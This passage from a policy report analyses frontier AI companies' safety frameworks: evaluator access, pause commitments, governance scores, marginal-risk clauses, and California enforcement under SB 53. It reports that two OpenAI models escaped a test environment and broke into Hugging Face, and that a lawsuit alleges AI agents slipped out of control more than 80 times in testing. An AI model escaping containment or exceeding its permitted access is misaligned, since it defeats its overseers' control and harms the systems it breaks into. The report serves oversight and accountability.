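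In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilot did not meet this promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the program as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

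### Checking the evaluators

Redactions can leave the public relying on trust even when an evaluator has excellent access and the company has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

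The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

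Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, since a report meant to reduce risk could increase it by helping competitors move faster. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Other experts might interpret the same evidence differently, but they can't see it. Sharing it confidentially with a second group of evaluators, or with a government body with the necessary expertise, would allow a check on METR's conclusions without informing competitors.

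### Scrutiny that a framework-only grade misses

None of these arrangements for embedded evaluators began as a commitment in a safety framework. Anthropic linked its announcement to a pledge it made in September and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI also presented its pilot as a way to meet the Accord. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's framework both predate these arrangements, so anyone regrading the two documents today would find no mention of the evaluators now working in the companies' offices.

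For its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model. OpenAI answered that government institutes and independent groups had tested early versions of its o3 model. OpenAI has described such work as a supplement to the evaluations under its framework. The SaferAI study gave the company 25% for outside repetition of capability tests because the framework left this to OpenAI's discretion. A company can therefore look quite different in a survey of its practices than in a grade of its written commitments.

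Google and Meta are even clearer examples of companies that allowed more outside scrutiny than their scores suggested. Google DeepMind and Meta each received 10% for external audit, but both companies joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents they use in-house.

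Graders still have good reason to withhold credit, because OpenAI could decline to renew Transluce's six-week pilot or Apollo's four-month one without departing from its framework. If Anthropic wrote METR's October terms into its policy, including the right to publish without a veto, it would probably earn the first score above zero for non-interference. It would then have to revise the policy openly to remove that right.

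## Enforceability: does the framework bind the company?

Enforceability is how far a framework binds the company to definite actions that someone else could check or compel. Auditors can check whether a company kept a commitment only if the commitment requires something. A company that says it "may consider" a pause, for example, can decline to pause without breaking that commitment.

Neither of the main rubrics covers enforceability in a single criterion. In the 2024 rubric of Alaga and colleagues, it falls under compliance, transparency and external scrutiny. In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues gave discretionary language ("we may consider") lower marks than firm commitments ("we will") throughout the 65 criteria. They also had one criterion for halting development and several for the people and committees who might stop a bad decision. Together, the rubrics suggest that a binding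 promise needs firm wording, a defined trigger, a required action, someone with the power to block a decision, and a consequence if the company breaks it.

### One promise, clause by clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains one of the firmer pause commitments. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. The Hugging Face breach was the first real test of this clause, and Nolan (2026) examined the clause afterward in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*.

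The word "halt" makes stopping mandatory, but it isn't clear what has to stop. "Further development" could mean work on the model that crossed the threshold or on every model at least as capable.

It is harder to tell whether the trigger has been met. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project both thought the incident appeared to meet the definition. Johnston also thought OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the models used might not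 have been severe enough.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in a different model, Astra. OpenAI acted on that possibility, which was more cautious than the wording required. But in both cases, OpenAI alone decided whether the trigger applied.

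The clause requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable standards. Read literally, it lets the company resume work after writing the standards down, even if its engineers need months to meet them. Only the looser requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk would still apply. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new standards, however, which the clause may have allowed.

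OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board can reverse it. Nobody else has to agree beforehand. The framework sets no penalty for a breach, so any consequence has to come from the board, the law or public criticism.

OpenAI's August announcement includes a rule that does better on several of these points. If its monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". The rule sets a time limit, names who must act, and makes stopping the default when they are unsure. But it covers only single incidents, and OpenAI published it in a blog post that the company can supersede without revising its framework.

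### The scores for pause commitments

No company scored above 50% for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each received 50%, and the other eight companies received 25% or less.

OpenAI lost marks because its promise to halt doesn't cover withdrawing a model it has already released. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. For models already in use, it promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Meta clearly committed to stopping if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios.

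xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Under this wording xAI could leave a dangerous system running without breaking any promise. It is difficult to see why this deserved the same score as OpenAI's "halt", given the study's own rule about discretionary language. The 50% scores therefore cover promises of quite different strength.

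Similar phrases also appear outside the pause commitments. G42 will seek outside advice on its safeguards "as deemed appropriate". Google DeepMind's safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. The company's frequent use of such phrases is one reason it finished just behind Meta overall. Stelling and colleagues also found companies promising to develop a measure later instead of describing it now. Anthropic, for instance, promised to develop plans to audit its security program, and Google DeepMind described "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations".

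Some of this vague wording is defensible, because a company that specifies a filter today for a model it will build in two years may commit itself to a filter that doesn't work. It could instead commit to a result and leave the method open, whereas "as appropriate" leaves both open. For example, it could promise that expert testers will get past the safeguards in no more than 2% of attempts. Engineers could then choose any filter, and outsiders could still tell whether the company kept its promise.

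### Who can say no

Even a firm rule needs someone willing and able to apply it when a launch is at stake. Banks and nuclear operators separate the people who take risks from those who challenge their decisions, and both groups from the auditors who check that the system works. Stelling and colleagues graded the AI companies on similar arrangements.

| Criterion | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
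| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; eight companies 0% |
| Committee that advises on risk | OpenAI 90% | Meta and Naver 25%; Anthropic 10% |
| People who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia 50% | Anthropic and Meta 25%; seven companies 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; seven companies 0% |
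| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine companies 10% or less |
| Protected reporting channels | Anthropic and G42 90% | Microsoft and xAI 75%; OpenAI 25% |

The median score for an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions to train or release models and made sure the policy had enough resources. The graders couldn't tell whether the officer was there to make decisions or to challenge them. The difference matters because an officer who has approved a release is poorly placed to judge independently whether it was a mistake.

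Internal auditors could provide that independent judgment, but seven companies did not mention them. Microsoft scored highest because its framework falls under the company's general corporate governance, which includes independent internal audit. It is unclear whether those auditors would examine the safeguards themselves or only the paperwork.

Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken its rules. Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, promised to protect them from retaliation, and planned a route to the board for complaints about the officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy but scored only 25% because its framework didn't promise to protect employees from retaliation.

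California has since made some of these protections mandatory. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's frontier AI law prohibits retaliation against employees or contractors who report catastrophic risks, and it requires anonymous reporting channels. The law firm ZwillGen adds that developers may not adopt rules that stop covered employees from disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a danger to the public or a breach of the law. A low score for reporting channels is therefore less worrying than it was in 2025 if the law covers the company.

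OpenAI has the most developed advisory body, the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. But OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and it can also decide without the group's participation because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

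OpenAI's rule lets leaders bypass the group even when there is no emergency, and they could use it to release a model as well as to withdraw one. A company might want such a rule because leaders may need to withdraw a model within minutes in an emergency, and waiting for the group would make things worse. If OpenAI allowed the bypass only for adding safeguards or stopping work, leaders could still act that quickly, and most of the danger would be removed.

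The board's Safety and Security Committee is the remaining check. It can demand reports from leadership, and the board "may" reverse a decision. That power is considerable, but the board doesn't have to use it, and a reversal may come too late if someone has already copied a newly released model's weights or used the model to cause harm.

### What OpenAI's framework requires and permits

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) drew on affordance theory to examine these powers more systematically. The theory studies how an object makes some actions easier and others harder. A high fence, for example, keeps people off a lawn better than a sign does.

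They classified passages of the framework by how strongly each one pushes OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee toward or away from an action. A passage can *demand* an action or *refuse* to allow it, and people cannot work around either. It can also *request*, *encourage* or *discourage* an action, which leaves a way around, or *allow* it. They also compared the risks OpenAI evaluates with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature.

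They reached three main findings:

- The framework requests evaluations in only a small minority of the risk categories and demands none.
- It encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm.
- It allows the chief executive to release still more dangerous models, particularly if other developers have done so.

The firmest rule in the analysis, and the only outright refusal, restricts the people responsible for safety advice. The Safety Advisory Group cannot block a decision by leadership to bypass it.

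Some of the other findings depend heavily on the method. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework cannot demand anything partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No written policy could demand anything by that standard, so this finding doesn't distinguish OpenAI's framework from a stricter one. The second finding is based on OpenAI dropping the labels "low" and "medium" because they hadn't affected its decisions. This permits the release of such models without extra safeguards, but "encourages" seems too strong. The 24 categories include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a framework for catastrophic risks isn't meant to cover. OpenAI tests for some of the others, such as bias, outside the framework.

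They also argue that the board's committee isn't independent because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads it. They cite OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, but Altman left the committee later that year.

The third finding is the most solid because it follows directly from OpenAI's text. It also qualifies the company's high governance scores. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory committee and 90% for its board committee. They noted that leadership could decide without the advisers, but they scored that weakness under a different criterion, the ability to challenge management, where OpenAI received 50%. A reader who sees only the two 90% scores would learn that OpenAI has the right committees, but not that a release can go ahead without approval from either.

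### When a competitor goes first

Four of the leading companies also have marginal-risk clauses, under which they judge a model's danger relative to what competitors' models already make possible. The clauses work in different ways.

| Company | What the clause does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Another developer has the dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic would add little risk |
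| OpenAI | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards in that area | Rigorous confirmation; no meaningful increase in overall risk; public acknowledgment; safeguards still stronger than the competitor's; evidence shared |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | The company can count only the risk its model adds to competitors' when deciding on a release | No stated method for weighing the risk |
| Meta | The threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | None beyond the definition itself |

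Meta's version perhaps has the widest effect because it is part of the threshold. If a competitor's model already enables an attack, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, so Meta's strictest rules may never apply.

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding. When the company added the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. That is accurate, but OpenAI would also have to admit publicly that it was changing its safeguards and keep them stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had made the admission, but to check whether its safeguards were stronger, they would need to know how well both companies' safeguards work.

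The argument for such clauses is that a company's restraint achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In the invented example from the discussion of risk tolerance, 20 criminal groups a year seek help from a company's model, and each group that gets it has a 1% chance of a successful attack. The company's safeguards let 2% of the groups through. A competitor then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards let 10% through.

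If every group uses only the competitor's model, the yearly risk is about 2% whatever the first company does. The first company could relax its safeguards until a group had a 9% chance of getting past them, and they would still be stronger than its competitor's and add no risk. But if the groups try both models, and getting past one company's safeguards doesn't affect the chance of getting past the other's, the yearly risk is about 2.3% with the original safeguards and 3.6% with the relaxed ones. Relaxing them would then increase the risk by more than half, even though the company would still be the stricter of the two. Whether a company adds little risk therefore depends on how attackers behave, which the company may not know.

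The larger worry is that standards could fall together. Once one company relaxes its safeguards, a second can cite it as a reason to do the same, and a third can cite both. Each can truthfully say that it adds little risk, but the total may be well above what any of them would have accepted alone. Stelling and colleagues describe this as an interdependence, in which one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the others.

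The Frontier Model Forum has replied that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a serious objection to expecting one company to hold out indefinitely, but a weaker one to fixed thresholds themselves, because the disadvantage disappears if every company has to meet the same thresholds. Companies probably can't arrange that among themselves, which raises the question of what the law can do.

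### Fines for breaking one's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a developer that breaches its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to prohibited statements and to failing to report incidents. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to impose these fines.

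SB 53 adds the consequence for violations that most frameworks lack, but it leaves the other parts of a binding promise largely to the company. Johnston says in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

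The first two public allegations against OpenAI show how much depends on the wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as High risk in cybersecurity. The missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect ones. Calvin thought the wording was clear, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI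 should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

The February dispute was about what OpenAI had meant, but the second allegation, in September, involved a much more definite promise that anyone can check against the company's safety reports. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini found no such tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying with SB 53 and pointed to its published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control as a category.

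Neither allegation appears to have led to a fine by early December 2026. But in August, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and in November he sued OpenAI. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Its first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53.

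CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents. The state still has to prove these allegations. If they are true, even an enforcer with legal powers had trouble getting the facts it needed, and a watchdog without those powers would have had less chance of getting them.

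Private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties, but some have sued AI companies under another law. In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They are seeking court orders instead of fines. If this suit or the state's succeeds, companies could face consequences for their safety claims even where SB 53 doesn't apply.

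The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. The obligations began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The Code's requirements for what a framework contains may matter more than the larger fines, because they prevent a company from complying simply by promising very little and keeping its word.

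New York followed California with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that the law would require large developers to publish safety protocols from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. So in late 2026, New York had no enforcement record to compare with California's.

### Whether penalties make promises vaguer

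Companies can be fined under SB 53 for breaking their commitments, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to stopping 98% of simulated attacks risks a fine if it stops only 95%, while one that commits to "appropriate" safeguards would be much harder to fine. Stelling and colleagues recognize that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but they see this as the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

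The February dispute suggests that companies do have an incentive to write ambiguous commitments. Ambiguous wording gave OpenAI a defense, while the clearer promise about risk tiers was harder to dispute, so OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to prefer ambiguous wording in future. A delayed launch could also cost a leading developer far more than a $1 million fine. The fine may therefore be too small to make a company keep an expensive promise but large enough to discourage it from writing a new one.

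When OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that its separate Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". A company could use such a division to keep courts from enforcing its more ambitious promises. This might not work, because a court might decide that both documents are part of the company's framework under SB 53.

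But the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's legal document is more specific than its voluntary one in some respects, including its treatment of loss of control and the risk tiers that caused the trouble in September. xAI and Google DeepMind also replaced some firm commitments with looser ones in August and September 2025, before SB 53's penalties applied to anyone, so companies evidently have other reasons to prefer flexibility. No published study appears to have compared frameworks from before and after the law in a way that separates its effect from those other reasons.

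OpenAI's planned revision of the Preparedness Framework will provide better evidence, because it will be the first revision since the penalties took effect. The worry about vagueness will look less serious if the new version keeps the word "halt" and clarifies when it applies. If OpenAI replaces "halt" with "may pause as appropriate", the fines will be one plausible explanation, alongside the cost of the summer's slowdown.

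Regulators could also reduce the incentive by requiring a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, identifies how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices California faces as it carries out SB 53. The state could require every framework to specify a measurable trigger for a pause, the action that follows, and the person who must order it. Companies would still choose the numbers, but they could no longer avoid liability by leaving them out.

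## How scores moved as frameworks were revised

A framework's score can change even if the company hasn't revised the framework. The graders may have adopted new criteria, read additional documents, added a new member, or become stricter. Readers have to rule out these causes before attributing a changed score to a revision, which they can only partly do from the published scores.

Frameworks that stayed the same are the best check on the grading, because any change in their scores must come from the rubric or the graders. OpenAI left version 2 of its Preparedness Framework unchanged from April 2025 until it announced a revision in August 2026. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force from May 2025 to February 2026.

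### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. It looked at how six companies tested their models for flaws, modeled threats and reduced risks, according to *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024). SaferAI rated companies again in July 2025, and then in the study by Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | SaferAI study |
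|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 ("moderate") | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | "Very weak" | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% |

The first column can't be compared with the other two because SaferAI changed what it graded. In 2024 it considered everything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. From 2025 it considered only safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 is 44%, so its score seems to have dropped by nine points in nine months, but the two scores are based on different material. Despite this change, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described the July ratings as the same analysis and pointed out that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had twice Meta's score in 2024.

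Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for the narrower scope. A framework is a formal commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did only once. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, which gave the larger ones an advantage. The criteria changed too. SaferAI derived the 65 it now uses from the paper by Campos and colleagues, which came out after the first ratings.

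The frameworks were changing at the same time. Meta and xAI had none in October 2024, and both published one in February 2025. That probably accounts for much of xAI's rise from zero. Meta now had a framework, and Google DeepMind's research no longer counted. Either change, or both, could explain why Meta overtook Google DeepMind, even if Google DeepMind's safety work had not become worse.

The last two columns are much easier to compare because SaferAI used 65 criteria both times and says it keeps its method fixed. But Anthropic lost a point without making any revision that could explain it. Whenever a company updated its framework during the study, the graders rescored the affected criteria and rechecked other companies' scores for consistency, so small shifts could occur anywhere in the table. A one-point difference therefore means very little. xAI's two-point loss is only slightly more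 informative, although its text did become weaker, which would explain a lower score.

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The study's 34% score for Anthropic applies to the policy before its February 2026 rewrite.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The first edition of the FLI Index, in December 2024, gave mostly Ds and Fs, according to an IEEE Spectrum headline quoted on the Future of Life Institute's page. Those grades covered safety as a whole, and overall grades are a poor guide to how frameworks scored. For example, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between winter 2025 and summer 2026, while its grade for safety frameworks stayed the same.

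| Company | Safety frameworks, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Documents the summer panel considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2; Frontier Compliance Framework |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Frontier AI Framework 1.1; Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 |

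Changes to the rubric probably didn't cause these score changes. The Future of Life Institute added two indicators to the summer edition, but both concern current harms. Safety frameworks were still graded on the same four indicators: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. But the institute gave the panel more background on American state laws, which may have affected what some reviewers expected.

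Changes in the graders or their standards are harder to rule out as a cause of the score changes. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, joined the panel for the summer edition. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, not all of them grade every area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. OpenAI's document didn't change and neither did its grade, which suggests that the panel's standards didn't change much, but a small change may not show up in a letter grade.

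Every change in the table is also a single grade step, which could reflect a very small difference in opinion. The institute converts letters to numbers, with 2.3 for a C+ and 2.7 for a B-, and averages them. It seems to round down, since Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 became a C+. Suppose six reviewers gave Anthropic's framework an average of 2.6 in both editions, and a seventh joined in summer and gave it a B+, worth 3.3. The average would rise to 2.7 and the grade from C+ to B-, even though no reviewer had changed their mind.

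For these reasons the letters say less about a revision than the wording does.

### How xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. The researchers compared the old and new texts and recorded which criteria lost marks.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version | Criteria that lost marks |
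|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to testing by external experts | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications | Outside verification of safeguards; outside repetition of safeguard tests; audit |
| xAI: notifying law enforcement | "Immediately" | "We may notify" | Escalation; information sharing |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases | "Will be updated" through testing and new threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
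| Google DeepMind: monitoring after release | Four specific sources of evidence, including misuse incidents | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", compared to 2020–2024 | Substantial acceleration compared to "historical rates" | Capability thresholds; risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | Two thresholds, with quantitative benchmarks | One general definition | Capability thresholds; risk tolerance |
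| Google DeepMind: competitors | No marginal-risk clause | The company may consider only the risk its model adds | Risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind: oversight | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |

Removing "2x" from Google DeepMind's framework was a small edit, but it made the promise much harder to check. Under version 2.0, an outsider could estimate how fast AI had progressed from 2020 to 2024 and judge whether the pace had doubled. Version 3.0 gives neither a multiple nor a definite period for comparison, so the company could decide that a threefold acceleration was not substantial without contradicting the text.

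xAI's revision is troubling for another reason. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests were above the thresholds in the draft. In August xAI published the final version of the framework, without those thresholds. The company may have decided that they were badly chosen, and a draft is not a binding commitment. But xAI removed them just after one of its models had exceeded them, and it published no explanation that would let outsiders judge whether it had a good reason.

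Stelling and colleagues caution that a company making such edits may be correcting a commitment it had set at the wrong level, or simplifying the public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, so that readers can tell whether a company is learning or backing down.

The overall scores barely moved despite these changes. xAI went from 18% to 16%, and Google DeepMind received 20% both times. Part of the reason is that each criterion has little weight. External audit makes up 2.5% of the total, so a company that fell from 50% to 10% on it would lose one percentage point overall. These companies also had few marks to lose on many criteria. Google DeepMind's additions in version 3.0, including coverage of harmful manipulation, probably offset some of its losses. A company can therefore weaken several commitments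 with little change to its total score.

Google DeepMind made further additions in version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the framework now has "tracked" capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe, below the critical levels for severe harm. It also has alert thresholds, set slightly before a critical level, to warn that a model may soon reach it. Although these changes ought to help the company act earlier, its grade fell from C+ to C. The panel criticized the company for lacking clear authority for decisions and any audit mechanism, and for effectively abandoning earlier pause commitments. Version 3.0 already had most of these weaknesses, so the lower grade may be due more to the reviewers than to anything Google DeepMind changed between the two editions.

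### What OpenAI removed and Meta added

Nobody has graded OpenAI's 2023 beta framework on the 65 criteria, so it has no score to compare with version 2's 33%. However, version 2 scored 0% for identifying unknown risks before release, and it would almost certainly have scored higher on that criterion if OpenAI had kept the beta version's search for new categories of risk.

OpenAI also added its marginal-risk clause in version 2, which a reviewer for the FLI Index considered a step back from earlier commitments. The panel graded the same OpenAI text in both editions of the Index, so its grades can't be used to measure the clause's effect. OpenAI's planned revision will allow a before-and-after comparison if the graders apply the same criteria. The panel has already recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group and commit to notifying authorities when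 a model crosses a risk threshold.

Meta's framework changed the most in substance. In 2025 it covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework of 7 April 2026 adds loss of control, with two outcomes the company wants to prevent. Meta first checks whether a model has the minimum abilities needed to contribute to either outcome. If it does, Meta tests the model on complex, realistic tasks and considers its propensity to behave dangerously.

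Meta also widened its strictest threshold, the Critical level. It used to cover only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and now also covers models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta now starts looking for new risks when a model is likely to contribute substantially to a threat scenario, which should be earlier than under the old rule.

For cybersecurity, Meta tests models on a set of simple challenges and moves those that do well on to harder ones. A model that scores below a set level on the simple challenges counts as "moderate or lower" risk. Meta discloses no such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the panel considered a serious gap. The reviewers also found that Meta had gone back on its pause commitments and gave its board no power over deployment. Still, Meta's coverage and thresholds did improve, which is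 consistent with its rise from D+ to C-. Of the four companies, Meta has the strongest evidence that revising its framework changed its grade.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024, about two weeks after SaferAI's first ratings. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced" and said the company still would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

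Anthropic also published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. In version 2.0 it extended the deadline to six months, saying this would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing.

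That explanation is reasonable, and few companies admit to lapses this small. But Anthropic missed a deadline and then doubled the time it allowed itself, and the new schedule still earned full marks in the SaferAI study. Grades apply to the current version of a framework, so a company can weaken its framework and still outscore its competitors.

Critics of version 2.0 objected mainly to its flexibility. One commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the policy had become more subjective. Anthropic no longer defined its tests in advance, the commenter said, and employees would instead design them as they went along, then send a Capability Report to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model. Under the SaferAI criteria, however, those reports helped Anthropic, which received 75% for reporting risks to management.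 Graders can therefore judge the same arrangement to be good governance or too much discretion, depending on the criterion.

The next two revisions made smaller changes. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs, and it split its threshold for AI research into two levels. In version 2.2, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard's promise of protection against theft by insiders. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, but a new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

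### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced much of the policy's structure. The last column of the table shows which of SaferAI's criteria each change relates to. Stelling and colleagues did not score these changes in their study.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Related criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate | No such promise | Pause commitment |
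| Safeguards for future models | Requirements for two levels beyond current abilities | Requirements for the next level only | Safeguards specified in advance |
| Security against state attackers | A requirement at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry | Security measures |
| AI that automates AI research | An "affirmative case" for safety once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommended "strong argument", at a higher threshold | Assurance processes |
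| Risks covered | Included radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations under assessment | These removed; sabotage by AI systems added | Coverage of known risks |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap | Transparency |

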